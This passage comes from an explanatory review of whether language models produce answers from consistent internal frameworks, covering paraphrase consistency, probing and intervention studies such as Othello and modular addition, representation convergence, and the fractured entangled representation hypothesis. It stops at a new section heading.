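# Do language models produce outputs from consistent underlying principles, and which design changes help?

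## What counts as a consistent framework

A large language model is a neural network that produces text by predicting what comes next. The best models now answer most factual and mathematical questions correctly, yet the same model may change its answer when a question is reworded. Researchers disagree about what such lapses mean. Correct answers might come from a stable internal account of the subject that the model occasionally fails to put into words correctly, or from many partial methods that agree most of the time. The difference matters to anyone who relies on a model in untested situations, because a general rule carries over to new cases and a collection of partial methods may not. The question is hard to settle partly because "consistent" has several meanings, and people often treat evidence for one as evidence for another.

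### How a language model produces an answer

Given a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, a model computes a probability for every token that could follow. In an example from Barolo's *From Tokens To Agents* (2026), a model given the words "The study found that" might assign 8% to "participants", 6% to "women" and smaller probabilities to thousands of other tokens. The surrounding software picks one token, usually with some randomness, adds it to the text and runs the model again. A setting called temperature controls the amount of randomness. At low temperatures the software nearly always picks the most probable token, and at high temperatures it picks unlikely tokens more often. Two runs on the same prompt can therefore differ even though the model has not changed.

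The network contains two kinds of numbers, weights and activations. Training sets the weights, of which a large model has billions, and they normally stay fixed while people use the model. The network computes activations for each input, so they change with every prompt. A pattern of activations that encodes something, such as the language of a text, is called a representation of it.

Most current models are transformers. This design stacks anywhere from a dozen to more than a hundred layers, and each layer does two things at every position in the text. An attention step draws in information from earlier positions, weighted by how relevant each one is. A small network then transforms the result at each position separately. Both steps add their output to a running total and leave the earlier contents in place. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey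 of research on the internals of neural networks, write the state after layer ℓ as a sum:

h_ℓ = h_0 + (attention output + small-network output, added up over layers 1 to ℓ)

Here h_0 encodes the input tokens. Two layers can add the same information to this sum, in the same form or in different forms, so the design allows a single shared representation but doesn't require one.

Training has two stages. In pretraining, developers adjust the network's weights over trillions of tokens so that it gives a higher probability to the token that comes next in the text. This produces a base model, which continues text and may continue an instruction instead of following it. In post-training, developers turn the base model into an assistant by training it on instructions paired with good responses and then rewarding the outputs that people prefer.

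Each token passes through a fixed number of layers, so a model that answers immediately can use only a limited amount of computation. Chain-of-thought reasoning gets around this limit by having the model write out intermediate steps, each of which becomes input for the next. Developers train reasoning models to do this by rewarding correct final answers to problems in mathematics, coding and logic.

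Someone who wants a more consistent model can change its architecture (how the network is wired), its training objective (what training rewards), or the tools around it, such as a calculator or a search engine. If a model gets long multiplication right by calling a calculator, its weights may be no better at multiplying than before.

### Four meanings

In the most familiar sense, a model is consistent if it gives the same answer to equivalent questions, and compatible answers to questions linked by logic or probability. In *Same Question, Different Answers*, Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026) tested the first condition with paraphrases that had passed several checks for unchanged meaning. They turned off random sampling so that any difference had to come from the wording. Besides ordinary accuracy, they counted the questions a model got right in every wording, which they call its reliable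 capability, and those it got right in at least one.

Questions that are related but not equivalent need a different test. *Latent Coherence* (Potash, 2026) uses the law of total probability, P(X) = Σ P(z) P(X | z), where z runs over the possible states of something hidden. Suppose a model gives a 70% chance that a news source is careful, a 90% chance that a claim is true if the source is careful, and a 40% chance that it is true if the source is not. These figures imply that the claim has a 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.4 = 75% chance of being true. If the model answers 60% when asked directly, its answers are inconsistent, and we can tell this without knowing whether the claim is true.

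In a more demanding sense, a model has a consistent framework if it reuses one internal procedure for a task wherever the task comes up. A circuit is the set of parts of a network that together carry out a task. A model could use one circuit or two to add numbers written as digits and numbers written as words. *Shared circuits predict whether LLMs generalize across formats in arithmetic reasoning* (2026) uses an independently located circuit to predict, problem by problem, whether a model's arithmetic will carry over between formats. Reuse can be partial. In *Shared Lexical Task Representations Explain Behavioral Variability In LLMs* (2026), prompts that gave examples of a task and prompts that gave an instruction shared on average 73% of the attention components tied to that task. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) compared 136 pairs of variants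 of the same task and found that a circuit identified on one variant often failed on the other, so a network may use different circuits for what people describe as a single task.

"Consistent framework" can also mean that the internal state matches the structure of the domain. Such a state is usually called a world model, which Gupta and Pruthi (2026), in *Beyond World Models*, define as an internal representation that tracks objects, their states and the rules by which those states change. Here, the term also implies that the network uses this representation to produce its outputs. A heuristic, by contrast, is a partial method that works on some inputs but does not express the general rule. Melanie Mitchell, in *LLMs and World Models, Part 1* (2025), describes a network that classified photographs of skin lesions as benign or malignant. It had learned to treat rulers as a sign of cancer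 because they appeared more often beside malignant lesions in the training photographs.

Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025), in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?*, define a world model precisely. In one of their examples, the world is a living room, a robot vacuum cleaner's camera turns the room into input, and a network turns that input into activations. The network contains a world model if a simple function, such as a linear one, can recover the robot's position on a floor plan of the room from those activations. They also add conditions to exclude trivial cases. A "learned" model must not already be readable from the raw input by an equally simple function. An "emergent" one must not be readable from the output either, since otherwise the task itself would have forced the network to hold it. A "causal" one must affect what the network does.

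The remaining meaning concerns belief and choice. Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, put 16 different requests to each model about each of 500 cases in three domains: screening for kidney disease, a game of hidden roles, and forecasts of social science experiments. Some requests asked for a probability, others for a decision or a bet. From part of the answers they inferred a single number z between 0 and 1, a latent belief, and used it to predict the rest. For a yes-or-no decision the prediction takes the form

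logit Pr(yes) = a + b · logit(z)

where logit(p) is the logarithm of p/(1 − p), and a and b are constants fitted for each request. If the answers had no common core, one number could not reconstruct them. For highly capable models it ranked the withheld answers correctly in roughly 80% to 95% of comparisons. Values fit the same scheme, with a stable ranking of outcomes in place of a probability.

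### How they come apart

A program can predict the next board in tic-tac-toe perfectly by looking up move sequences in a stored table. Li and colleagues use this example to show that perfect accuracy does not require a model of the game. A larger table could list every wording of each question it covers, with the same answer beside each wording, and its answers would never contradict each other. They would still have no common mechanism, since changing one entry would leave the others as they were, and the table could not answer a question outside the list.

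The reverse case is a single correct rule with a noisy readout. A network could compute every sum by one sound procedure, while the sampling step picks a wrong digit one time in twenty. Its answers would then conflict even though the mechanism behind them is shared and matches arithmetic. Asking the same items in three wordings, as in Potash's experiment, can distinguish such noise from real disagreement. GLM 5.3 and Gemini 3.8 Flash had the same average gap between the direct answer and the one implied by their other answers, about six percentage points near the middle of the scale. GLM's gaps scattered around zero as the wording changed, so averaging several answers would remove much of the problem. Gemini's gaps varied just as much, but around values away from zero, and asking again does not remove that offset.

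A coherent framework can also be false. Gupta and Pruthi note that people can hold a mental model of a superseded theory, such as the Earth-centred system. A network built on that theory could answer every question about the planets consistently, use one mechanism for all of them, and make bets that match its answers, while its internal state represented the Sun as circling the Earth. *When Judges Agree and Are Wrong* (2026) reports a milder case in existing models, with consistent but wrong answers under paraphrase at a rate of about 5% for GPT-5.5 and 6% for Claude Opus 4.5.

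Beliefs and values can also be consistent or inconsistent independently of the rest. A route planner may have an accurate map and search it with one reliable procedure but pick its destinations at random, so it has a world model but no stable goals. Conversely, Smolin and Wilder found that a weaker model's replies to differently framed decisions can sometimes reflect one underlying number even though the replies conflict, much as two badly marked thermometers can track the same temperature but show different readings.

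### How much inconsistency is arithmetic

Suppose a model answers each of five equivalent versions of a question correctly 95% of the time, and its errors are independent of one another. The chance that it gets all five right is

0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 ≈ 0.77

If errors are independent, a model with 95% accuracy gets all five versions of a question right only 77% of the time. Chance agreement on a wrong answer adds almost nothing to its consistency, since five errors in a row would occur about three times in ten million. To get all five versions right 95% of the time, the model would need about 99% accuracy on each.

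Independence is an assumption, and it gives a joint score near the low end of the possible range. The score can be as high as 95%, if the model fails on all versions of the same 5% of questions, or as low as 75%, if no two errors fall on the same question. A score near 95% suggests that there are questions the model can't answer however they are worded, while a score near 77% suggests that its errors depend on the wording or on chance. Errors of the second kind are easy to fix if they are independent, because a majority vote over the five versions would be right 99.9% of the time.

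Joint consistency falls below accuracy partly because errors compound across questions, so a large gap alone does not show that a model lacks a stable framework. A gap larger than independent errors would produce is more informative. In *Controlled Reformulation Testing for Logical Consistency in Large Language Models* (2026), GPT-5.4-mini without extended reasoning answered 98.9% of base questions correctly but was consistent on only 60.3% of the question families built from them. Independent errors at that rate, over five versions, would have left about 95% of families consistent. Much of the loss came from one kind of rewrite, which turns "if A then B" into "if not B then not A".

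### Reading a network and changing it

Researchers cannot tell from answers alone whether one mechanism produced them or whether an internal state matches the domain. They therefore examine the network's activations, most often with a probe, a small and usually linear model trained to predict a property of the input from those activations. Probes have recovered the positions of the pieces from networks trained only on lists of Othello moves. If a probe predicts the property accurately, the information is present in the activations. To check that the probe has not just fitted noise, researchers can retrain it on random labels and compare the two scores.

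Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, the standard review of the method, identified its main weakness as the disconnect between the probe and the network under study. Later layers may never use the information the probe detects, which may be left over from earlier processing. The probe may also detect something that merely correlates with the property, as word frequency correlates with part of speech. A powerful enough probe can even learn to compute the property from activations that do not encode it in any useful sense.

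For this reason researchers also intervene. They change the internal state and watch the output. Barez and colleagues describe three ways to do it. One can erase the property, by subtracting from the activations their component along the direction w that the probe found:

h′ = h − (h · w / ‖w‖²) w

Researchers can copy the relevant activations from a run on one input into a run on another and see whether the output changes accordingly. They can also add a chosen direction to the activations to push the output one way, which is called steering. Li and colleagues point to a clear early case, a 2017 network that predicted the next character of Amazon reviews and had a neuron that tracked whether a review was favourable. The network wrote negative text when the experimenters held that neuron at zero and positive text when they held it at one.

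Probing a model's activations and intervening on them often give different results. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) studied a vision model that counts objects. Probes could easily read the count from certain positions in the last layer, but replacing the activations there left the prediction unchanged. Replacing activations in the middle layers flipped the prediction, although probes found little information about the count there. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) separated the features that only a probe relied on from those that both the probe and the model relied on. Removing the shared features flipped the model's output far more often than removing the same number of probe-only features.

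Interventions also have weaknesses. If erasing a representation changes nothing, the network may hold a second copy or have another route to the same output. If steering works, the cause may be an unintended side effect. Even a clean result usually supports only a limited claim, because a network can use a world model for part of its output and heuristics for the rest. Li and colleagues think many networks do this, including the Othello ones.

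### Four views

The evidence is compatible with four views of what produces a model's answers. One is that training on enough data produces unified internal models, because a compact account of the world predicts text better than many separate tricks. The opposite view is that training produces a patchwork of partial methods that cover the training data well but fit together badly. A third view is that consistency is found mostly in the persona, the character a model presents after post-training, and little in the underlying network. The fourth is that the transformer architecture is an obstacle to consistency, so more data and better training will not be enough without changes to the architecture.

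## The case that training produces unified internal models

Pretraining optimizes only next-token prediction, but one argument holds that a model of the world arises anyway because it improves prediction. A network trained to continue records of a board game cannot memorize every possible game. Statistics about which moves often follow which help somewhat, but the legal moves depend on where the pieces stand. A network that tracks the position can continue any game, including games unlike those in its training data. As training reduces error, the network learns the easy regularities first, and most of the remaining error comes from moves that can be predicted only from the position. With enough data and a large enough network, tracking the position then becomes the best way to improve. By the same reasoning, a network that predicts text about the world well enough should come to represent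 what the text describes. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, has speculated along these lines, as Melanie Mitchell notes in *LLMs and World Models, Part 2*.

The argument concerns what training would reward, and a network might still reach low error some other way. Predicting the next token also requires only the facts that bear on that token, not a full account of the situation. Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn (2026) explain how training can produce the rest of that account in *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors*. Later positions in a text draw on earlier ones through attention, so a prediction error at word 50 also changes what the network learns to compute at word 10. And because a transformer applies the same weights at every position, a computation it learns for the positions where it helps also runs at all the others. When the researchers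 blocked both effects in small transformers, probes had much more trouble reading features that the next token did not require.

### A board inside the network

The best-known evidence comes from the board game Othello, in which two players take turns placing black and white discs on an eight-by-eight board. A move is legal only if it traps a line of the opponent's discs between the new disc and another of the player's own, and the trapped discs then change colour. A disc may change colour many times, so a list of moves does not directly show which player's disc is on each square.

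Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained an eight-layer transformer on 20 million Othello games made up of random legal moves. Each game was a list of squares, such as E3, D3, C5, and the network received no board, disc colours or rules. On new games, its top prediction was illegal 0.01% of the time, compared with 93.29% before training. To check for memorization, they retrained the network without any game that started with C5, one of the four possible opening moves. The error rate rose only to 0.02%.

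They then trained probes to predict from the activations whether each square was black, white or empty. Linear probes got more than 20% of squares wrong. A small neural network used as a probe got only 1.7% wrong at the best layer, compared with about 26% on an untrained transformer. Mitchell was not convinced at first, because a probe that powerful might itself compute the board from activations that held only a compressed list of the moves.

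Li and colleagues answered much of this worry with an intervention. They picked a square and adjusted the activations at the latest move until the probe classified that square's disc as the other colour. They repeated the adjustment through the remaining layers and compared the network's predictions with the legal moves on the altered board. The predictions contained 0.12 errors on average, compared with 2.68 without the edit. The edits worked just as well on boards that no legal game can reach, with 0.06 errors against 2.59. No game in the training data leads to such a board, so the network could not have produced these predictions from a memorised game.

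Li and colleagues acknowledged in their 2025 paper on world models that editing several layers falls short of the ideal test, which would replace the board at a single point that all later computation has to pass through. Their explanation is that the network builds the board over several layers and uses it while still building it.

Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, found a simpler code in the same network. It marks squares as "mine", "yours" or "empty" from the point of view of the player to move. "Mine" means black on one turn and white on the next, which is why linear probes had failed to find a fixed direction for black. With the new labels, linear probes were more than 99% accurate in the later layers. To change a square, the researchers only had to add a vector:

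x′ = x + αd

Here x is the activations, d is the direction the probe found for "mine", "yours" or "empty" on that square, and α sets the size of the edit. Flipping a disc this way left an average of 0.10 errors, and erasing one left 0.02, compared with about 2.7 without an edit. This result also answers the earlier objection, because a linear probe is too simple to reconstruct a game from a list of moves. Mitchell and some collaborators tried to disprove the result and failed.

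The finding holds across several networks. Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, trained seven language models on Othello and recovered the board layout from all of them with up to 99% accuracy. *Emergent World Beliefs* (2025) recounts later work that found similar board representations in chess networks.

A stricter test of unity is to train one network on two games with conflicting rules, since it could keep a separate board for each. Chawla, Hall and Lovato (2026) did this in *MetaOthello*, using ordinary Othello and variants such as one in which trapped discs disappear instead of changing colour. A probe trained on one game could edit the network's internal board for the other almost as well as that game's own probe. In another variant, they kept the rules but scrambled the names of the squares. The directions representing the board in the two versions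 at first looked unrelated, with a similarity of 0.03. After a rotation, their similarity was 0.98, compared with 0.68 for random directions put through the same procedure. The network had learned one board and used it with both sets of names, which is close to what the unified view predicts.

### Many local rules

Nanda and colleagues point out that the network cannot compute the board by replaying the game one move at a time, as a person would, because a transformer would need a layer for every move and this one has eight layers for up to 60 moves. They also found that, from about the middle of the game, the network sometimes computed the legal moves at an earlier layer than the full board, and that it did so more often towards the end. As the board fills up, any square still empty becomes more likely to be a legal move, so simpler cues may be enough. Editing the network's internal board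 late in the game still changed its predictions as intended, so the network seems to have more than one way to find legal moves.

Mitchell describes a 2024 study in which a group of student researchers looked at individual neurons. One neuron carries out the rule that if A4 was the last move and B4 and C4 are occupied, then B4, C4 and D4 now belong to the other player. The rule covers one small part of the board, and other neurons correct it when it is wrong, as it sometimes is. The students conjectured that the whole board comes from adding up many such rules, with no compact algorithm behind them. Mitchell compares this to Ptolemy's epicycles, which predicted the planets fairly well without a simple underlying account, and doubts that such a set of rules would carry over to a ten-by-ten board.

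Singh, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT*, measured how far this description goes by fitting a short decision tree to each neuron, with the board state as input. In one late layer, the trees explained more than 70% of the variation in 913 of 2,048 neurons. Switching off the neurons for one pattern lowered the probability of the move about twice as much in positions where that pattern made the move legal as in positions where a different pattern did. However, more than half of the layer does not fit the description, and the researchers cite other work on circuits that update ownership across the whole board without following local rules.

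Rofin and colleagues found that linear probes read the board squares that affect the next legal moves more accurately than the others, and that the gap grew in deeper layers. They link this to results from inductive bias probes, in which Othello networks tend to confuse boards that allow the same next moves. Cao, Hindupur and Ba (2026), in *From States to Dynamics*, found that the total probability the network gives to illegal moves rises during the game, to 7.1% by move 58. The earlier figure of 0.01% counted only the network's top prediction.

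Supporters of the unified view can still claim that the network represents the board internally, that its predictions depend on this representation, and that the same representation can be used with more than one set of rules. Critics can claim that much of the computation that builds the representation and derives moves from it consists of local rules, and that nobody has found the rules of Othello written compactly in the weights. Both claims can be true, because a collection of local rules can produce a single shared representation.

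### Addition as rotation

Researchers did find a single general procedure in one small task, modular addition. The task is to add two numbers and keep the remainder after dividing by a fixed number, much like adding hours on a clock. The fixed number in these experiments is often 113, which gives 113 × 113 = 12,769 possible questions. *The Geometric Inductive Bias of Grokking* (2026) uses a typical set-up, training a network on 30% of the questions and testing it on the remaining 8,939. The network soon answers the training questions correctly, but it learns to answer the others only much later. This delayed generalization is called grokking, and changes to training or design can shorten the delay.

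Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, worked out what a small transformer does after grokking. It treats each number as an angle. As *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* (2023) sets out the steps, the network first represents the input a by cos(ωa) and sin(ωa), and does the same for b. The frequency ω is 2πk/113, for some whole number k. Then it combines the two:

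cos(ω(a + b)) = cos(ωa) cos(ωb) − sin(ωa) sin(ωb)

sin(ω(a + b)) = sin(ωa) cos(ωb) + cos(ωa) sin(ωb)

These are the school identities for the sum of two angles, and they amount to turning by a and then by b. Finally, the network gives every possible answer c the score

cos(ω(a + b − c)) = cos(ω(a + b)) cos(ωc) + sin(ω(a + b)) sin(ωc)

A cosine reaches its maximum of 1 when its angle is zero or a whole number of turns, so the c with the highest score is the one that equals a + b up to a multiple of 113. For 100 + 50, the angle goes once around the circle and stops at the position for 37, the correct remainder, so the network doesn't have to check whether the sum has passed 113.

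One frequency would be enough in exact arithmetic, but it leaves little margin between the correct answer and nearby wrong ones. With k = 1, an answer that is off by one scores 0.998, almost as much as the correct answer. With k = 30, the same wrong answer scores −0.10. The network adds the scores for several frequencies, and only the correct answer scores high on all of them.

This is one algorithm for all inputs because the steps are the same for every pair of numbers. Unlike the entries in a lookup table, the answers all rely on the same few waves, and Nanda and colleagues confirmed their account partly by removing individual waves from the network. They also divided training into three phases, in which the network memorizes answers, gradually builds the rotation circuit, and then removes the memorized answers. Accuracy on new questions jumps only in the last phase because until then,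 as *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023) explains, the memorized solution adds noise that obscures the general one. A network can therefore contain a general rule for some time before its answers reflect it.

Other networks arrive at related solutions. *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) found the same trigonometric identities in an image generator that adds pictures of numbers. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) concludes that two known transformer solutions, nicknamed "clock" and "pizza", carry out the same abstract algorithm despite differing in their details. However, *Towards Empirical Interpretation of Internal Circuits and Properties in Grokked Transformers* (2024) reports that networks without attention can use a method that does not rely on these identities. Modular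 addition also favours a general rule unusually strongly, because one short formula covers every case. Little in natural language is so regular, and these results do not show how language models add ordinary numbers.

### Shared circuits in a commercial model

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, March 2025) provides evidence from a commercial language model, Anthropic's small Claude 3.5 Haiku. To trace the model's circuits, the researchers replaced parts of the network with simpler, interpretable components and followed the steps from prompt to answer. When asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the model first represented "Texas" internally and then answered "Austin". The researchers could observe and manipulate this intermediate step.

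Anthropic also asked whether a separate "French Claude" and "Chinese Claude" run side by side or share a common core. Given the same prompt in three languages, the model used similar circuits, some independent of language and others specific to one. The shared circuits were more prominent in Claude 3.5 Haiku than in a smaller, less capable model. This fits the idea that models become more unified as they get larger, although comparing two models cannot establish a trend.

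When the model wrote rhyming verse, it selected possible rhyme words, such as "rabbit", before starting the line, and those words shaped the rest of the line. A model that only reacted to the previous word would not do this. How common such planning is remains uncertain. Rofin and colleagues studied Gemma 2, a small open model from Google, on ordinary text and found that a simple readout can partly predict tokens several places ahead. The features that mattered most for later positions contributed less to this look-ahead than the features used to predict the next token. They conclude that this look-ahead comes from neighbouring tokens needing similar information rather than from planning. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues found that a strong chess network represents its best future moves and that in some positions its choice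 of move depends on them.

### Do different models converge?

If the structure of the world shapes what networks learn, different networks should end up with similar representations. In 2024, Huh and colleagues proposed the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, which holds that networks' representations become more alike as the networks grow, even between text models and image models, because they all approach a shared statistical model of reality.

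Two networks have no common coordinates, so researchers compare how each one arranges the same inputs. A local measure takes an input x, lists its k nearest neighbours in network A and in network B, and computes the overlap:

overlap(x) = |N_A(x) ∩ N_B(x)| / k

Global measures, such as centred kernel alignment (CKA), compare the similarities between all pairs of inputs. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026) tested whether the growth in similarity with model size survives a correction for chance, since larger networks and the choice of the best-matching layers can both inflate the scores. According to *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026), the growth largely disappeared on global measures but remained on local ones. As models get larger, they become more alike in which inputs they place near each other, but not in how far apart they place them.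 In *From Plato to Aristotle*, Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) reply that the correction itself can remove a global trend when applied to the maximum over layers, so they consider global convergence an open question.

It is also unclear where the similarity comes from. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) compared language models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters and found that untrained networks were more alike (CKA 0.864) than trained ones (0.612). A good part of the similarity must therefore come from the shared architecture. The similarity that remained after training was concentrated in the early processing of the input and was strongest on hard problems, where the models' reasoning failed. CKA is a global measure, the kind most in dispute, so these scores do not rule out the agreement on neighbours. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) calls the evidence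 for convergence overwhelming but says there is no consensus on what the representations converge to.

Even complete convergence would not settle whether models are consistent. Networks that learn from similar text could acquire the same shortcuts, and two models can sort their inputs the same way but then reason from them differently.

### When answers do not follow the internal state

The more serious problem for the unified view is that a network may contain a structure that does not govern its answers. *LLM world models are mental* (Robertson and Wolff, 2025) tested for this with pulleys. GPT-4, GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus, all now old models, were given computer code that draws a pulley system and asked for its mechanical advantage, the factor by which it reduces the force needed to lift a weight. The true values ran from 1 to 5. GPT-4o did best, with 26.1% correct, where guessing would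 give about 20%. The number of pulleys predicted the models' estimates better than anything else, so the models seem to have been counting pulleys, which gives only a rough estimate.

The models did much better at comparing a working system with the same parts scattered at random. They picked the working one 81% of the time, but their explanations did not match the drawings. GPT-4 justified one correct choice by saying that the system had more pulleys, when both had three. Robertson and Wolff suggest that the models encoded something about the arrangement that influenced their answers but did not appear in their explanations. That information cannot have been very detailed, because GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus did no better than chance (51%) when the alternative was a system with its parts connected but arranged so that no force reached the weight. The researchers did not examine activations,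 so their results are clearer evidence that any internal model was limited than that the networks failed to use it.

de Langis, Öncel and colleagues (2026), in *Mary, the Cheeseburger-Eating Vegetarian*, compared internal states and answers directly. They used 25 pairs of short stories that differ in one passage. In one version Mary has been a strict vegetarian for ten years, in the other she has never worried about her diet, and in both she orders a cheeseburger. Probes on six open models, with between 7 and 72 billion parameters, could tell from the activations at the end of that sentence whether it contradicted the story, with 80% to 96% accuracy. The models' own ratings were much less informative. On a seven-point scale of coherence, Qwen2.5 7B gave the coherent stories an average of 6.63 and the incoherent ones 6.61. Llama 3.1 70B separated them best, with 6.5 against 4.6. Two reasoning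 models did not solve the problem, and sometimes objected to harmless details instead.

*When Language Describes the Impossible* (Lee, 2026) reports a smaller gap of the same kind. Gemma 3 4B, another small Google model, had to classify statements such as "This sentence is false". A probe separated coherent from incoherent statements with a balanced accuracy (which weights both classes equally) of 0.79, compared with 0.67 for the model's own labels. This is weak support, because there were only 85 statements and every coherent one was written as a control.

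The story result may not show that the models detected the contradiction and then ignored it. The probe had an easier task, because the researchers applied it to the relevant sentence, while the model had to judge a whole story. By the last word of the story, probe accuracy had also fallen to between 60% and 82%, although the model might still have been able to retrieve the information through attention. The probes may also have detected surprise instead of contradiction. To test this, de Langis and colleagues added a passage explaining that another character had mistaken Mary for a vegetarian, which makes the cheeseburger unexpected but coherent. Probes could barely distinguish these stories from the contradictory ones, with accuracies between 41% and 64%. The models also reacted more strongly to events that clash with general knowledge, such as rain in a desert, than to characters who act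 against their established traits, a difference that did not appear in human reading times. If the signal was mostly surprise, the models never built a correct account of the story that they could have suppressed.

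## The case that training produces a patchwork of partial methods

According to the patchwork view, a language model uses many partial methods, each learned because it reduced error on some of the training data. The model would therefore answer correctly when those methods cover a question and unreliably otherwise. Proponents of this view reject the unified view's claim that a network that predicts well enough must have found the structure behind its data. Training compares only a network's outputs with the data, and networks with very different internals can produce the same outputs, so a disorganized network can score as well as an orderly one.

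Kumar, Clune and colleagues (2025) make this case at length in *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*. They use "representational optimism" to mean the hope that good representations develop on their own as developers add data and computing power. To challenge it, they compared two networks that produce the same output but were created in different ways. Both networks are small enough for a person to inspect every unit.

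### Two networks that draw the same skull

Each network in the study draws a single picture. It takes a pixel's coordinates x and y and its distance d from the centre, and returns the pixel's hue, saturation and brightness. Running the network on every pixel produces the picture, which is therefore a complete record of how the network responds to its inputs. Nobody could compile such a record for a language model. The researchers could also map each hidden unit's activation (a hidden unit sits between the input and the output) by colouring every pixel accordingly.

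The first network came from Picbreeder, a website where visitors bred pictures. A visitor chose favourites from 15 pictures, and the software randomly changed the networks that generated them to produce the next generation. The networks started small and grew as some changes added units or connections. Visitors could publish a picture for others to develop further, and the site set no target. In the line of descent that led to a skull, left-right symmetry appeared early, between steps 20 and 36, followed by something like a face and later the skull.

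To make the second network, the researchers rewrote the evolved one as a standard layered network that performs the same computation. They then replaced its weights with random numbers and trained it to output the colour of each pixel in a 256-by-256 image of the skull. They used gradient descent, the method behind almost all modern networks, which repeatedly adjusts every weight a little in the direction that reduces the error. After 100,000 rounds, the network drew a skull that looked the same as the original.

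The evolved network's hidden units produced only 24 distinct patterns. These became symmetric in the early layers and stayed symmetric, and different units corresponded to the skull's outline, eyes, nose and mouth. The trained network produced far more patterns, many of them lopsided and full of fine, irregular detail. The left and right halves of its patterns matched only in the final layer, so it had apparently learned the two sides of the skull separately.

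The researchers then varied one weight at a time to see how the picture changed. In the evolved network, one weight changed the height of the skull's mouth and another closed one eye, and the picture remained a skull. Changing a weight in the trained network produced meaningless distortions. The researchers saw the same contrast in networks that drew a butterfly and an apple. One weight in the evolved apple network swung the stem around the top of the apple, while weights that resized the trained network's apple also altered its stem.

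### The fractured entangled representation hypothesis

Kumar and colleagues call the trained network's organization a fractured entangled representation (FER). A representation is fractured if the network splits the information behind one concept into disconnected pieces and uses different pieces in different contexts. It is entangled if behaviours that should be independent affect one another. In an image generator, for example, the units that change a person's hair colour might also change the leaves in the background. The opposite ideal is a unified factored representation (UFR), which encodes each concept once and keeps independent concepts apart. Kumar and colleagues hypothesize that conventional training towards a fixed objective tends to produce FER, and that large models may have this problem too.

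Their explanation centres on the order of learning. The evolved skull inherited symmetry from its ancestors, so later features developed on top of it. Gradient descent trained the network directly on the finished picture, with nothing to make it learn symmetry first. Language models are likewise trained on arithmetic and calculus at the same time. If a network needs some arithmetic to predict a calculus text before it has learned arithmetic properly, it may develop a separate shortcut for calculus and keep it.

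Kumar and colleagues predict that fragmented principles will harm generalization, creativity and continual learning. Where training data are sparse, a network has to extend principles it learned elsewhere, and it may fail if it holds them only as fragments tied to particular contexts. They expect this to matter most at the edge of human knowledge, where little text exists. Creative work involves changing some features of a thing while preserving others, which the trained skull network could not do. Continual learning means acquiring new skills after the original training. If a network does arithmetic one way for calculus and another way for physics, a better arithmetic method learned in calculus will not improve its physics.

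The experiment bears most directly on the prediction about creativity, because varying the weights shows which new pictures are easy to get from each network. The researchers did not measure any of the three harms in a language model.

### From one picture to a language model

A network trained on one picture of a skull gets the same error whether it stores the two halves separately or stores one half and reflects it. The result therefore shows what gradient descent does when learning a general rule does not lower the error. Training on a million skulls would favor learning the symmetry more strongly. Kumar and colleagues raise this possibility and suggest training on two skulls, then four, then eight, but they did not run the experiment.

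The evolved networks also had an advantage in their units, which apply functions such as sine waves and bell curves. A bell curve has the same value at x and −x, so a single unit can make a pattern symmetric. The trained network had these functions too but did not take advantage of them. Trained networks with the plain units common in modern systems were just as disorganized, although the study has no evolved network of that kind for comparison. Human selection is harder to rule out as an explanation. People like symmetry, and over many generations they favoured pictures with it, while gradient descent received only pixel colours. Kumar and colleagues point to a 2011 experiment that gave the same kind of evolutionary algorithm Picbreeder images as fixed targets, without people steering the search. The resulting networks were more bloated than the originals. This suggests that the open-ended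 search mattered more than the choice between evolution and gradient descent.

Another worry is that the trained network may have been orderly in some combination of units and looked messy only unit by unit. To check, the researchers redrew the activations along their main directions of variation, which made them slightly tidier. They also changed many weights at once in random directions, a test that does not depend on how the network is divided into units, and the trained network's skull image still lost its structure.

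The skull network still differs from a transformer in architecture. A transformer applies the same weights at every position in a text, so it shares a good deal of computation by design. Nothing comparable in the skull network's design led it to treat left and right alike. Kumar and colleagues accept that features of modern architectures may already reduce FER.

Later work on the same kind of network suggests that gradient descent can produce organized networks. In *Compositionality Emerges in a Narrow Depth-Connectivity Regime*, Do, Shah and colleagues (2026) kept the sparse wiring of an evolved network, reset most of its weights and retrained it. Its hidden units were partly organized and tended strongly towards symmetry. They also started from a dense trained network, repeatedly removed units that nearly duplicated others in the same layer, and retrained what was left. This reduced one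 network from 5,477 weights to 343 and gave clearer, more symmetric patterns. Other ways of removing the same number of weights did not have this effect. The result also depended on depth. The best number of layers differed for each picture, and networks with more or fewer layers were less organized.

To score organization, Do and colleagues nudged each weight and used an image-reading AI model to check whether the picture still showed, say, a skull. The score is the share of weights that pass. A weight with almost no effect on the picture also passes, so the score partly measures robustness. Sheppard, Albalak and colleagues (2026) report in *Are UFOs Real?* that Kevin Xu's 2026 undergraduate thesis, *Measuring and Mitigating Fractured Entangled Representations in Neural Networks*, instead applied image-analysis measures to the patterns of the hidden units. One of these measures, total variation,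 adds up the differences between neighbouring pixels. Sheppard and colleagues also trained a network on the butterfly by ordinary gradient descent and found that a few of its hidden units captured some of the symmetry. None of these image experiments used a transformer, so the case for fractured entangled representations (FER) in language models has to rest on evidence from language models.

### Arithmetic by pattern detectors

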